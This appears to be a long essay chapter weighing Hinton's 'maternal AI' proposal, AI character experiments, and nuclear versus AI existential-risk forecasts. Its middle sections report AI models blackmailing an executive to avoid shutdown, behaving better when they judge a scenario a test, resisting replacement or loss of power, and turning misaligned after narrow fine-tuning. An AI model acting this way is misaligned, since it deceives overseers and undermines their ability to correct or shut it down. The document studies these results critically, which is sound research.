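The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal instincts in humans depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms, as TechCentral.ie reported. Computers have no hormones, but they might have something that does the same job, just as a calculator adds without neurons. The difference still weakens the analogy between mothers and AI as evidence. We know that evolution can produce mothers who care for their babies, but we can infer little from that about whether a company can produce software that cares for its users.

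Hinton doesn't claim to know how to train AI to care for people. He called his mother-child proposal "the best I can do here, so far". *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) reports that when he was asked in November 2025 whether work on it had begun, he answered "Not really". Nearly a year later, *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) noted that researchers still had no reliable way to ensure that a superintelligence would put human safety first.

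LeCun thinks he has had a method for years. In a reply covered by The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he called Hinton's idea a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI", which is built so that it can act only to achieve set goals within set guardrails. Some guardrails would be simple, such as not running people over, or not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. Others would be subservience to humans and empathy. He compares the guardrails to the drives that evolution gave animals, and notes that parental drives also lead people to look after the helpless young of species they might otherwise eat.

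Engineers can define an arm, a knife and a distance fairly exactly for a robot, but nobody has a comparable definition of empathy. LeCun's two broader guardrails, subservience and empathy, also conflict when a robot's owner orders it to do something cruel, because subservience requires it to obey and empathy requires it to refuse.

### Can the public bring up an AI?

Gawdat also compares humans and AI to a family, but he casts humans as the parents. In an interview with Thought Economics about his book *Scary Smart*, he gave up on controlling superintelligence, arguing that the smartest hacker in the room always gets through the defences and that competition discourages companies from trying. He would rather people act like good parents, whose children will then take care of them. If people ask a superintelligence to solve climate change and it doesn't have our interests in mind, he says,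 it will get rid of humans. If it does, it will think that "Mummy and Daddy are the problem, but I love Mummy and Daddy", and look for a way for them to travel without burning fuel.

In *Mo Gawdat on the unstoppable growth of artificial intelligence*, Gawdat suggests that AI would learn from people's everyday conduct. He asks people to stop sharing deepfakes, to object to AI built for spying, gambling and killing, and to use helpful kinds, such as translation tools. He ignores videos of women doing squats because, after he clicked on a few, his feed contained little else. He admits none of this makes a difference while so few people do it, but he thinks the machines would change if everyone did.

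He relies partly on our good example, but he also believes that AI will find the right answers for itself, and that these will favor abundance and life because that is how "life itself" works. He told Thought Economics that life doesn't kill the tigers to save the deer but makes more of both. This is close to the young Yudkowsky's faith that intelligence leads to goodness by itself. The example is strange, because tigers multiply by eating deer. An AI that took nature as its model of benevolence could treat us very badly.

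Gawdat's claim about teaching is partly true. A recommendation system learns from clicks which videos a person will watch, so someone who skips the squats teaches it about his habits but not about kindness. A language model learns from what people write, including a great deal about kindness, but the company that builds it chooses the texts and then trains the model further to answer in some ways and avoid others. One team at the company might therefore influence the model more than a million people behaving well online.

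According to El HuffPost's *El Nobel que dejó Google avisa*, Hinton said that you can't build intelligence and assume goodness will follow, and that you probably wouldn't teach your child to read from the diaries of serial killers. That advice makes sense for children, but an AI that had never read about murder might be poor at noticing when someone was planning one.

### Care in a very small world

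Csaba Balogh, who works in health data science at Semmelweis University in Budapest, has tried to build something like Hinton's mother in a world small enough to check completely. He reverses the roles by having a "mother" network train a "child" network to care about other people, after which the child continues without the mother.

At each step there is a 50% chance that one of the two people, Anna or Béla, asks for water, and the child network has two steps to bring it. The network earns more by doing its own task, which Balogh compares to a child who would rather keep playing a video game. Sometimes the water is poisoned, and the network can use a step to swap it for clean water.

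Balogh fixes in advance what counts as harm. An outcome that harms nobody gets a grade of 1, leaving someone thirsty gets 0.2, and poisoning someone gets 0. The network learns to grade each action by the worst harm it will be unable to rule out afterwards. Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps are left. Playing on for one step hurts nobody immediately, but it gets 0.2 because it leaves too little time to swap the water and then deliver it. Handing over the water gets 0, and swapping it gets 1. A veto then blocks every action graded below 0.5, as long as a better one exists, so the network swaps the water.

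The veto does something that a mere preference for helping couldn't. Suppose instead that the network multiplied the reward for each action by its grade, and that bringing water earned 3 points. It would then abandon Anna as soon as the game was worth more than 15 points, because

*0.2 × 15 = 1 × 3*

and a large enough prize would outbid any grade above zero. Under the veto, no prize is large enough. In Balogh's trials, networks protected in this way caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. In a second small world, where the network prepares a reply before speaking, they got through 270 episodes without a harmful word, even after further training had deliberately made harmful and harmless replies harder to tell apart.

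Balogh also proves that if a network's objective and inputs contain nothing about what happens to other people, it will learn the same behavior whichever outcomes we label as harmful. Any care for people therefore has to come from its objective or inputs. This result is correct but unsurprising, and it doesn't show that language models can't learn to care, because their training material is full of information about what happens to other people.

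As a test of Hinton's proposal, the experiment leaves out the hardest parts. It works because someone wrote down what counts as harm, and 27 kinds of situation cover everything that matters in Balogh's main construction, but nobody can do the same for a city. Balogh didn't test a child more capable than its mother, and he has no general result on whether the network would choose to keep its veto if it could remove it, as Hinton expects a caring AI to do. The network is also not much like a mother. Left to itself, it would play, and it brings the water only because of a rule it can't change, which LeCun would recognize as a guardrail.

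### Would a virtuous AI do as it's told?

In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) tested what else might result if developers managed to give an AI a good character.

Del Pinal and colleagues used Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic. Developers start with a model trained only to be helpful, which will explain, for example, how to steal a grandfather's wallet. Another model criticizes and rewrites its answers according to a written list of principles, the constitution. Developers then train the first model on the rewritten answers. Del Pinal and colleagues wrote three constitutions. In the "virtuous" one, which follows Aristotle's ethics, the model should pursue excellence with honesty, temperance and justice, and with a sense of its own dignity and autonomy. In the "subordinate" one, which follows Aristotle's notorious account of the natural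 slave, the model should obey people, care for humanity and accept the role people give it. The third is a general list of principles for being helpful and harmless.

They trained versions of three open models, Mistral-7B, Qwen3.5-35B and Mistral Large, and looked for two kinds of danger. One was willingness to help users do harm, such as making weapons or spreading misinformation. The other was attitudes that would be dangerous in a much more powerful AI, which they tested by asking each model whether it would endorse 779 statements about wanting power, wealth, self-improvement or freedom from monitoring.

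| Constitution | Help with harmful requests | Endorsement of risky attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| **Virtuous** | Low | Highest |
| **General helpful and harmless** | Low | In between |
| **Subordinate** | Highest of the three | Lowest |

The Mistral-7B models showed this pattern at every level of training. When Del Pinal and colleagues gave a model with the general training increasing amounts of the virtuous training, it made more risky endorsements. The subordinate training reduced these endorsements but made the model easier to misuse.

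Models don't always act on what they endorse, so Del Pinal and colleagues also tested their larger models in fictional office jobs. In 50 scenarios, another AI played someone with plausible authority who pressed the model to give up a power, such as the power to act without approval. In another 240, the model read in its inbox about a plan by the organization, such as replacing it with a better model. The virtuous models resisted significantly more than the subordinate ones in both sets of scenarios.

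This is evidence that developers can't get everything they want from a model's character at once. A model that refuses a dictator because it trusts its own judgement may also refuse the people who want to switch it off, while a model that defers to people will also defer to bad people.

But the title claims more than the experiments show. Del Pinal and colleagues wrote autonomy and dignity into the virtuous constitution, so it isn't surprising that their models stood up for both. The office tests counted a model as acting against a decision if it blackmailed someone, but also if it merely argued or asked for it to be reconsidered, which we would accept from any employee. The attitudes counted as risky include wanting to be more creative. Del Pinal and colleagues say they measured dispositions that would make a powerful AI more independent of us, not what it would do with that independence.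 They write that a virtuous superintelligence might decide to let us flourish, but that the decision wouldn't be entirely ours.

Del Pinal and colleagues also didn't test Hinton's idea of an AI that cares for humans as a mother cares for her child. Devotion to someone weaker is a different trait from Aristotelian pride, and it would be worth testing a constitution written around it. Such tests matter commercially too, because Anthropic's 2026 constitution says the company wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent", though it also asks Claude not to undermine human oversight. In effect, Anthropic is trying to combine the virtuous and subordinate models, which Del Pinal and colleagues didn't test either.

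### Do models share less when they think?

Economists measure generosity with games, and researchers now play the same games with language models. In the public goods game, each of four players has, say, 100 points, and chooses whether to keep them or put them in a pot. The organizer doubles the pot and divides it equally. If everyone contributes, everyone ends up with 200 points. If one player keeps his points and the others contribute, he gets

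*100 + (2 × 300) / 4 = 250*

and they get 150 each. Keeping the points always pays better for the individual, but if everybody does it they all stay at 100.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o play this game once in each of 100 trials. It contributed 96% of the time, but 33% of the time when they made it work through 15 steps of reasoning first. Asking it to reconsider its first decision had a similar effect. They then compared ordinary models with "reasoning" models, which developers train to think at length before answering, and added the prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give away.

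| Model | Contributed to the pot | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Average share given away |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 96% | 95% | 50% |
| **o1 (reasoning)** | 20% | 16% | 42% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 100% | 96% | 47% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking** | 2% | 3% | 30% |
| **DeepSeek V3** | 23% | 3% | 49% |
| **DeepSeek R1 (reasoning)** | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 99% | 100% | 41% |
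| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking at length** | 93% | 96% | 32% |

Every reasoning model shared less than its non-reasoning counterpart, which lowered the reasoning models' earnings when they played each other. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by benefiting from GPT-4o's contributions. As the rounds went on, GPT-4o contributed less often and o1 more often, and in groups with two of each, the overall contribution rate settled a little below 50%.

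These results may not show that more thought makes AI greedier in general, because Claude barely changed. If it does, that would weaken the case for expecting kindness to grow with intelligence.

The two Claude rows also make the cleanest comparison because they show the same model with extended thinking off and on, whereas o1 and GPT-4o differ in more than reasoning. DeepSeek V3 hardly cooperated even without extra reasoning.

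The big drops also have a more mundane explanation. The games involved no real money or victims, so a model that worked out the textbook answer may have been treating them as an exercise. Similarly, a student who writes in an exam that betrayal is the rational move in the prisoner's dilemma may still be a good friend. In one of the trials that Li and Shirado describe, GPT-4o drew up its own reasoning steps, and the last was to "ensure self-interest".

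Results from newer models fit the view that training affects cooperation more than reasoning does. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The models had become much alike in competitive games such as auctions, where most played close to the theoretical best. But their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than the model's size, generation or ability to reason.

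These differences between the models are a problem for Gawdat's view, because the companies train them on much of the same human writing. If the public's example decided how an AI behaves, the models should have turned out more alike. The result fits better with Hinton's view, which depends on developers being able to add care. It also fits the orthogonality thesis fairly well, since the models' skill at competing did little to predict their willingness to share.

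### What do models do when people are in the way?

A model gives up little by sharing points. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what models value more generally. They asked each model to choose the outcome it preferred in each of hundreds of pairs, then looked for a scale of utilities that would explain its choices. Larger and more capable models chose more consistently, as if they had a real ranking. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and some models valued their own welfare above that of some humans. More capable models were also more opposed to future changes in their values.

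Presumably nobody at OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to have that exchange rate, so if it is real, it shows that models can develop values their developers didn't choose. But it may be largely an artifact of how it was measured. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that small changes in how a question is laid out can change the preferences a model seems to have. The forced choice between two one-line descriptions also makes a model pick one, even if it would treat both groups alike in practice.

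In *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), Anthropic researchers tested models' actions rather than their stated preferences. They gave 16 models from several companies the job of handling email at an invented firm. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of trials, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek R1 in 79%. Telling the models not to endanger people or exploit personal information reduced the blackmail but didn't end it. Heylighen put the chance of a comparably wicked suggestion at zero, but these models blackmailed the executive despite having all learned from human writing.

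Lynch and colleagues built the scenario to leave the model few other options, and they knew of no such case in ordinary use. The 96% rate is therefore weak evidence of how often blackmail would happen in a normal office. Still, a model that cared about the executive as a mother cares about her baby wouldn't have blackmailed him even with few other options. Del Pinal and colleagues modelled their office scenarios partly on this work, and their results suggest that the answer depends heavily on what character developers train into the model.

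### How easily can training undo good behavior?

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) found that a model's character can also change by accident. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of a narrow task, writing code with security holes without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or offering dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o almost never did this. In the version published in *Nature* in 2026, they reported rates of up to about 50% in a more capable model.

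In a control experiment, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples didn't turn nasty. The code was identical, so something about the purpose behind it must have made the difference. A natural reading is that the original model had learned what sort of assistant would secretly give people bad code, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere.

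Good traits may spread in the same way. Del Pinal and colleagues trained some models only on ordinary harmful requests, like the one about the grandfather's wallet, and these still answered questions about power and shutdown in line with their constitutions. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*) found that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to realign a model that narrow training had made misaligned.

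This is both encouraging and alarming for Hinton's idea of an AI that cares for people as a mother cares for her baby. Developers might not need to list everything a caring AI should do, because a model that picks up the general idea can apply it to new cases. But if a few hundred more training examples could change whether the model cares, its care would be far less dependable than a mother's.

### From good tests to a far more capable system

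A model that has passed every test of kindness anyone has thought of could still sometimes fail. If it passes all *n* independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. After 1,000 tests, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a million copies that each made ten such decisions a day would fail 30,000 times a day. Most of those failures might be small, but a single failure by a powerful AI might be catastrophic.

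Even this assumes that the tests resemble the decisions. Balogh found out what can happen when they don't. When he trained his mother network mainly on situations that its child was already getting into, the error he could see was about one in a million, but the error over all possible situations and actions was between 13% and 27%. He could fix this by training the network on actions the child hadn't chosen, because his world was small enough to list them all.

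A superintelligence would face choices that no present model has. Today's models can't seize the world's data centres, so we have never seen one decline to do so when it could. We can only ask models what they would do or stage the situation, and they may detect that it is staged. Hinton calls this the "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker whose vehicles polluted less in emissions tests than on the road, ABC Color reported. In the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 sometimes wrote in its reasoning whether it thought the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the trials where it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was a test. What a model writes about its beliefs may not be accurate, but a gap that large makes it hard to trust good behaviour in tests.

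Bad test results are therefore more informative than good ones. Blackmail in a test shows that a model's training didn't produce reliable care, but a model that behaves well may care about people or may only be doing what it has learned the examiners want, as Dung's professor would.

Optimists can answer that developers could build up to superintelligence in small steps. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can watch how it behaves in real use, correct it and use it to help check the next. This is a good argument if progress is gradual and developers take the time to fix the problems they find. It's much weaker if an AI improves as suddenly as Soares expects, or if each generation also gets better at recognizing tests.

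Researchers could also look for care inside the model by studying the computations that produce its behavior. But Hinton warned in Tenerife that AI systems may move to more efficient internal languages that humans can't follow, and he doubted that we have long to intervene while we still understand them.

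## Are people a greater danger to themselves than AI is?

Hinton wants AI to care for us because he expects it to take control, while Gawdat is more worried about the people who control it now. In the last century, people fought two world wars, then built enough nuclear weapons to kill billions and more than once came close to using them by mistake. Superintelligent AI has harmed no one because it doesn't exist. If AI mainly gives people more power to do what they already do, we may be in more danger from each other than from any goal a machine develops.

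### Gawdat's diagnosis

Gawdat sets out his reasoning most fully in an interview, Info-Tech Research Group's *Ex-Google Officer on AI, Capitalism, and the Future of Humanity*. It comes to this:

1. Intelligence has no moral direction of its own. People can use it to create abundance or to destroy everyone.
2. People with power or wealth fear losing it to a rival who gets ahead in AI, so they race to build it and will use whatever they build.
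3. AI magnifies whatever they use it for, which at present is mostly killing, spying, gambling and selling.
4. So AI will do great harm, and the harm will come from human "stupidity" rather than from the machine.

Gawdat uses "stupidity" to mean being clever enough to run a country or a corporation but not to talk to the enemy. He thinks more intelligence usually leads a person to do more good until they reach that point.

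His main example is the atomic bomb. He asked an AI he calls Trixie, with which he is writing a book, why scientists would build something they suspect might hurt humanity. Its main answer was that they fear someone else will build it first, as the Americans feared Germany would. It added that the Germans had given up within months. The history is more complicated but supports him. The German army had lost hope of a quick bomb by 1942, though some German physicists kept working on reactors. American investigators learned in late 1944 that Germany was far from building a bomb. The Manhattan Project continued anyway, and the United States used its bombs on Japan.

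Gawdat calls the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, which undermines his talk of stupidity. Two brilliant generals who can't trust each other will both arm, and each will be right to, given what the other is doing. Cleverer leaders wouldn't solve this unless they could also check that the other side was keeping its promises. Gawdat hopes for a treaty, but thinks countries sign one only when they face mutually assured destruction or can see mutually assured prosperity.

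His first premise is close to the orthogonality thesis, and it is hard to reconcile with his hope that a superior AI, once in charge, would stop our wars. If intelligence doesn't steer an agent toward good or bad goals, it isn't clear why greater intelligence would lead an AI to stop them.

Gawdat's conclusion also goes further than his premises. He treats intelligence as something people apply, like electricity. That may be true of a translation tool, but an AI that pursues its own goals could do harm nobody asked for. In Anthropic's tests, some models blackmailed an executive without being told to. So Gawdat gives good reasons to expect people to do harm with AI, but no reason to think AI would do less harm on its own.

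In an August 2025 podcast interview, transcribed in The Singju Post's *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* (2025), Gawdat forecast 12 to 15 bad years, lasting until about 2040. He said there were already signs in 2024 and predicted more in 2026 and "a clear slip" in 2027. He expects more war, constant surveillance and a few trillionaires who own the machines that do everyone else's job. He called it a "human-induced dystopia using AI". When he published *Scary Smart* in 2021, he still thought people could change course, but now he thinks they can only make the bad years shorter or milder.

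Gawdat doesn't show how he arrived at 12 to 15 years. He told Info-Tech Research Group that the handover to AI, which he expects to end the bad period, was five to seven years away, or 12 at most. He also said that anyone who claims to know the future is too arrogant. The forecast would also be hard to score, because it covers so many troubles that some would probably get worse whatever happened.

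His explanation of war is even weaker. He notes that the world spent $2.71 trillion on war in 2024, and concludes that governments fight many of today's wars to use up ageing weapons so they can buy new ones. But armies routinely replace old weapons in peacetime, and the United States and Russia have scrapped tens of thousands of nuclear warheads without firing them.

Gawdat expects "a lot of pain for a lot of people" but doesn't predict human extinction. His claim differs from the one Yudkowsky and Soares make about AI, and needs different evidence.

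### Machines that obey, machines that blunder and machines that help

Some people fear that AI will serve its owners too well. Tyrants have always needed soldiers who are willing to shoot. In August 1991 an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup it was supposed to support collapsed within days. Obedient drones would have stormed it. Franzen, for example, fears that people will send AI against other people, which could happen even if the AI worked as intended.

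Anyone who worries that a tyrant will use obedient drones is assuming that developers have solved the problem that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, which is how to make a very capable AI obey. If they haven't, the tyrant can't control the drones either, and everyone is in danger, including the tyrant. The two fears are compatible, because we could fail to control AI, or we could succeed and give control to the wrong person.

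*Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, an older essay answering Stephen Hawking's warnings, argues that the danger comes from machines that aren't clever enough. Its author, a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, thought computers would never really understand anything. But he feared that autonomous weapons facing each other could very quickly turn a small clash into a catastrophe. That danger doesn't depend on whether machines can understand things. A harmless example of similar escalation occurred in 2011, when two automated booksellers on Amazon each based their price for a textbook about flies on the other's and drove it above $23 million before anyone noticed. Missile strikes couldn't be reversed the way a price can.

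The sceptic in Persuasion argues that AI is more likely to prevent disasters than to cause them. He suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" in the doomers' argument, and says the result sounds much more plausible. An AI that can design a deadly virus can also design a vaccine, perhaps one that works against all such viruses. He also lists asteroid strikes, runaway climate change and supply chain collapse as dangers AI might help us avoid.

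AI could both prevent disasters and cause them, so the plausibility of either claim tells us little. A virus can also spread before there is a vaccine for it. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024) that researchers had several Covid vaccines ready within a year, far faster than experts had thought possible, but the pandemic may still have killed more than 25 million people. To know whether AI would prevent more harm than it caused, we need some idea of how big the other dangers are.

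### A near miss in the Sargasso Sea

On 1 October 1962, four Soviet submarines left Kola Bay, in the Arctic, for Cuba, each carrying one torpedo with a nuclear warhead. Three weeks later, President Kennedy announced a blockade of the island. By 27 October, the most dangerous day of the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American carrier group had surrounded one of the submarines, B-59. The National Security Archive (2022), which collects declassified documents, has published several accounts of what happened on board.

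The American ships dropped practice depth charges, which make a loud bang, to signal the submarine to surface. The crew of the destroyer USS Beale resented having to use such mild charges. An article on the National Security Archive's website reports that they stuffed hand grenades into toilet-roll tubes, which fell apart deep underwater, letting the grenades explode beside the hull. Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio interception team, recalled that it felt like sitting in a metal barrel while somebody hit it with a sledgehammer.

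Orlov describes about four hours of this in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. The batteries were almost flat, the temperature was 45 to 50°C, and the air was so bad that men on duty fainted one after another. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, couldn't reach Moscow. After an especially loud explosion, he lost his temper and ordered an officer to get the nuclear torpedo ready. He shouted that maybe the war had already started up there, and added, "We will die, but we will sink them all." Then he calmed down, talked to two other officers and brought the submarine to the surface.

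Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, told the story differently in 2012. In his version, Savitsky gave the order after surfacing at night to charge the batteries. American planes flew low over the submarine with searchlights on and guns firing. Savitsky thought he was under attack, called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo, and tried to get below, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was still on the conning tower and saw that the Americans were only signalling. He called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the man in charge of the torpedo.

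Neither Orlov nor Ketov was on the tower. Arkhipov was, but he said little about it when he spoke at a Moscow conference in 1997. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he says that a plane's searchlights blinded the captain, and that when the captain could see again, it was clear the plane had been firing past the submarine. He doesn't mention a nuclear order or his own part. He does say that the captain could have ordered an emergency dive without thinking, and that once they were under water, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at them or around them. The submarine's instructions allowed it to use conventional weapons if attacked.

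Several things had already gone wrong by then. The submarine had no reliable link to Moscow, and the crew followed the crisis through bits of American public radio. Their equipment wasn't built for warm seas. The Americans had chosen a signal that was hard to tell from an attack, and they didn't know how close Savitsky came to answering it. Arkhipov's judgement prevented a launch, perhaps with help from a blocked stairway. As a further safeguard, two other officers would have had to confirm a launch.

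A nuclear war could have begun without either Savitsky or Kennedy wanting one. Savitsky was exhausted, half-suffocated and badly informed, which doesn't fit Gawdat's description of a man too stupid to talk to his enemy. Kennedy had dreaded this kind of incident, and asked his advisers whether they could avoid having their first exchange of fire with a Russian submarine.

In 1983, a Soviet satellite falsely reported five American missiles after sunlight reflected from clouds registered as their launch, and the software meant to filter out such errors missed it. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought five missiles was an odd number for a surprise attack, and ground radar showed nothing. He decided not to report an attack. According to RFE/RL, Russia's UN mission later said that one person could not have started or prevented a war, because a launch needed confirmation from several systems.

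Near misses alone aren't enough to work out how likely nuclear war was in any given year. They show that errors were common, but also that somebody or something caught each one. According to Russia Matters, General George Butler, who took over America's Strategic Air Command in 1991, credited our escape to "skill, luck and divine intervention", and mostly to the last. A Soviet planner might have answered that the safeguards worked.

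### How a small annual risk adds up

Suppose that the chance of nuclear war is 0.2% a year. The chance of getting through one year is 0.998, and the chance of getting through a hundred years in a row is that number multiplied by itself a hundred times. So the chance of at least one war in a century is

*1 − 0.998<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.18*

or about 18%. At 1% a year it would be 63%. The real risk isn't constant, since October 1962 was far more dangerous than most months, but for small risks the calculation works about as well with an average.

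We can't determine the true annual risk of nuclear war from the historical record. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and there has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since. If the risk were 0.2% a year, the chance of avoiding war for that long would be about 86%. At 1% a year, it would be about 46%. The absence of nuclear war is some evidence for the lower figure, but it wouldn't be surprising under the higher one.

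Expert opinion is the main alternative. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, which describes itself as the largest systematic survey of nuclear risk experts so far, asked how likely it was that a nuclear catastrophe would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The experts put it at 5%. The public's estimate was 10%, which was ten times that of the superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. If we treat these as risks over twenty years and assume they stay the same, a century contains five such periods, and the experts' figure grows to

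*1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.23*

while the superforecasters' 1% grows to about 5%.

Small improvements add up in the same way. The experts thought that regular reviews designed to catch accidental launches could cut the risk by a fifth. If the risk is 0.2% a year, that would lower the chance of war over a century from 18% to about 15%.

A steady annual rate suits nuclear war better than superintelligence, because the weapons and rivalries that could cause a nuclear war are there every year. If the main danger from superintelligence comes when people first build one, the risk might be low for years, rise sharply, and then either pass or end in disaster. Spreading that risk evenly over a century would make the next few years look safer than they are, or the distant ones more dangerous.

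### Mass death and extinction

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams to debate the century's worst dangers. It published the results in 2023. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, compares the superforecasters' median answers with Ord's estimates in his 2020 book, *The Precipice*. The tournament defined a catastrophe as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left.

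| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 (superforecasters) | Extinction by 2100 (superforecasters) | Existential catastrophe by 2120 (Ord) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| **AI** | 2.13% | 0.38% | 10% |
| **Engineered pathogens** | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| **Natural pathogens** | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| **Other natural causes** | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.01% |
| **All causes** | 9.05% | 1% | about 17% |

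The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI was about five times as likely to kill practically everyone. Dividing their extinction figures by their catastrophe figures gives a rough idea of why. About one nuclear catastrophe in 50 would end in extinction, compared with about one AI catastrophe in six. (These are ratios of medians, so they don't describe any one forecaster's beliefs.)

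A nuclear war would eventually end. Survivors in New Zealand, for example, would face terrible years, but no enemy would still be hunting them. Ord says there is no known scientific way for an all-out war with current arsenals to cause extinction. An AI that wanted people gone, however, could keep hunting survivors. Some forecasters replied that it would have little reason to devote the considerable resources needed to kill millions of people in remote places, which may explain why they expected most AI catastrophes to leave survivors too.

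The tournament's AI experts were far more worried than the superforecasters, with median estimates of 12% for an AI catastrophe and 3% for extinction by AI. Their estimate for mass death from AI was well above the superforecasters' estimate for mass death from nuclear weapons.

Ord puts the risk from AI at a hundred times the risk from nuclear war, while the superforecasters put it at five times. Hadshar writes that the two agree about the ratios between AI, nuclear and natural risks, but in the table they agree only roughly, and only on the ratio of nuclear to natural risks. They also disagree about engineered pathogens, which Ord puts above nuclear war and the superforecasters put below it. Part of the gap over AI exists because they were estimating different things. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen without anyone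 being killed. McCoy's zoo might well meet that definition, but it would not count as a catastrophe or an extinction in the superforecasters' tournament.

Ord revisited his estimates in February 2024 without giving new numbers. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because the worst emissions paths now looked unlikely and scientists had narrowed the range of likely warming. He thought nuclear risk had risen, because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in two years, and a foundation that provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace had pulled out. He saw mixed changes in the risks from pandemics and AI. For AI, language models at least contain a great deal of information about human ethics, so the difficulty now is "making them care", but the largest companies on Earth had joined the race to build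 them. In a later podcast, The Generalist's *Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity*, he still put the total risk for this century at about one in six.

In a newer survey, experts ranked AI first even as a cause of mass death, if AI capabilities advance rapidly by 2030. Under that condition, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gave a 10% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 15% chance that any cause, including AI, would. AI would thus account for about two-thirds of the danger, and war, disease and everything else for the rest. This may be a smaller change than it looks, because AI experts in 2022 had already put the risk from AI at 12% without that condition.

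Human conflict looks worse when the forecasts cover shorter periods and lower death tolls. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) estimated a 23% chance that war would kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years, and a 22% chance that a natural pandemic would. Wars on that scale have happened many times. Gawdat's forecast of a painful period before 2040 could come true with disasters of this size alone, so the extinction figures don't count against it.

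They do count against his larger claim that people in control are more dangerous than AI in control, if "dangerous" means likely to end the species. Ord, the superforecasters and the AI experts all consider AI more likely than nuclear war to do that. The claim that people are the greater danger is therefore stronger when the question is what might kill someone in the next ten years than when it is whether anyone will be alive in 2200.

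The same figures allow a rough test of the Persuasion sceptic's argument. By the superforecasters' estimates, causes other than AI add about 7 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, so AI would have to prevent about 30% of that risk to offset the 2.13 points it adds. For extinction, other causes add about 0.6 points, and AI would have to prevent about 60% of that. Preventing every asteroid strike and supervolcanic eruption would offset only about a hundredth of the extinction risk from AI. The forecasters may already have allowed for some help from AI in their other answers, which would make the true balance somewhat better. AI might plausibly prevent more deaths than it causes in ordinary disasters and still be the most likely cause of human extinction.

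A larger risk does not necessarily deserve more of any new funding. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, but when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, they gave AI the largest share. Hadshar suggests they considered AI underfunded relative to the size of the risk.

### Why sceptics distrust the numbers

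Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored until then, so the tournament paid people for predicting what the other forecasters would answer. People who did this well tended to give lower risks, which might mean that better forecasters worry less. But the superforecasters scored higher because they were good at predicting each other. They are a fairly small social group and have discussed forecasting together for years, so their scores may show only that they know how the others in their group think. Their good forecasting record comes mostly from short-term questions about politics and economics.

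The organizers also hoped that the teams would persuade each other, and that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead to shared answers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that this didn't happen. After months of debating the same arguments, the AI experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction by AI was still about eight times the superforecasters'. At least one group is badly wrong, and we don't know which.

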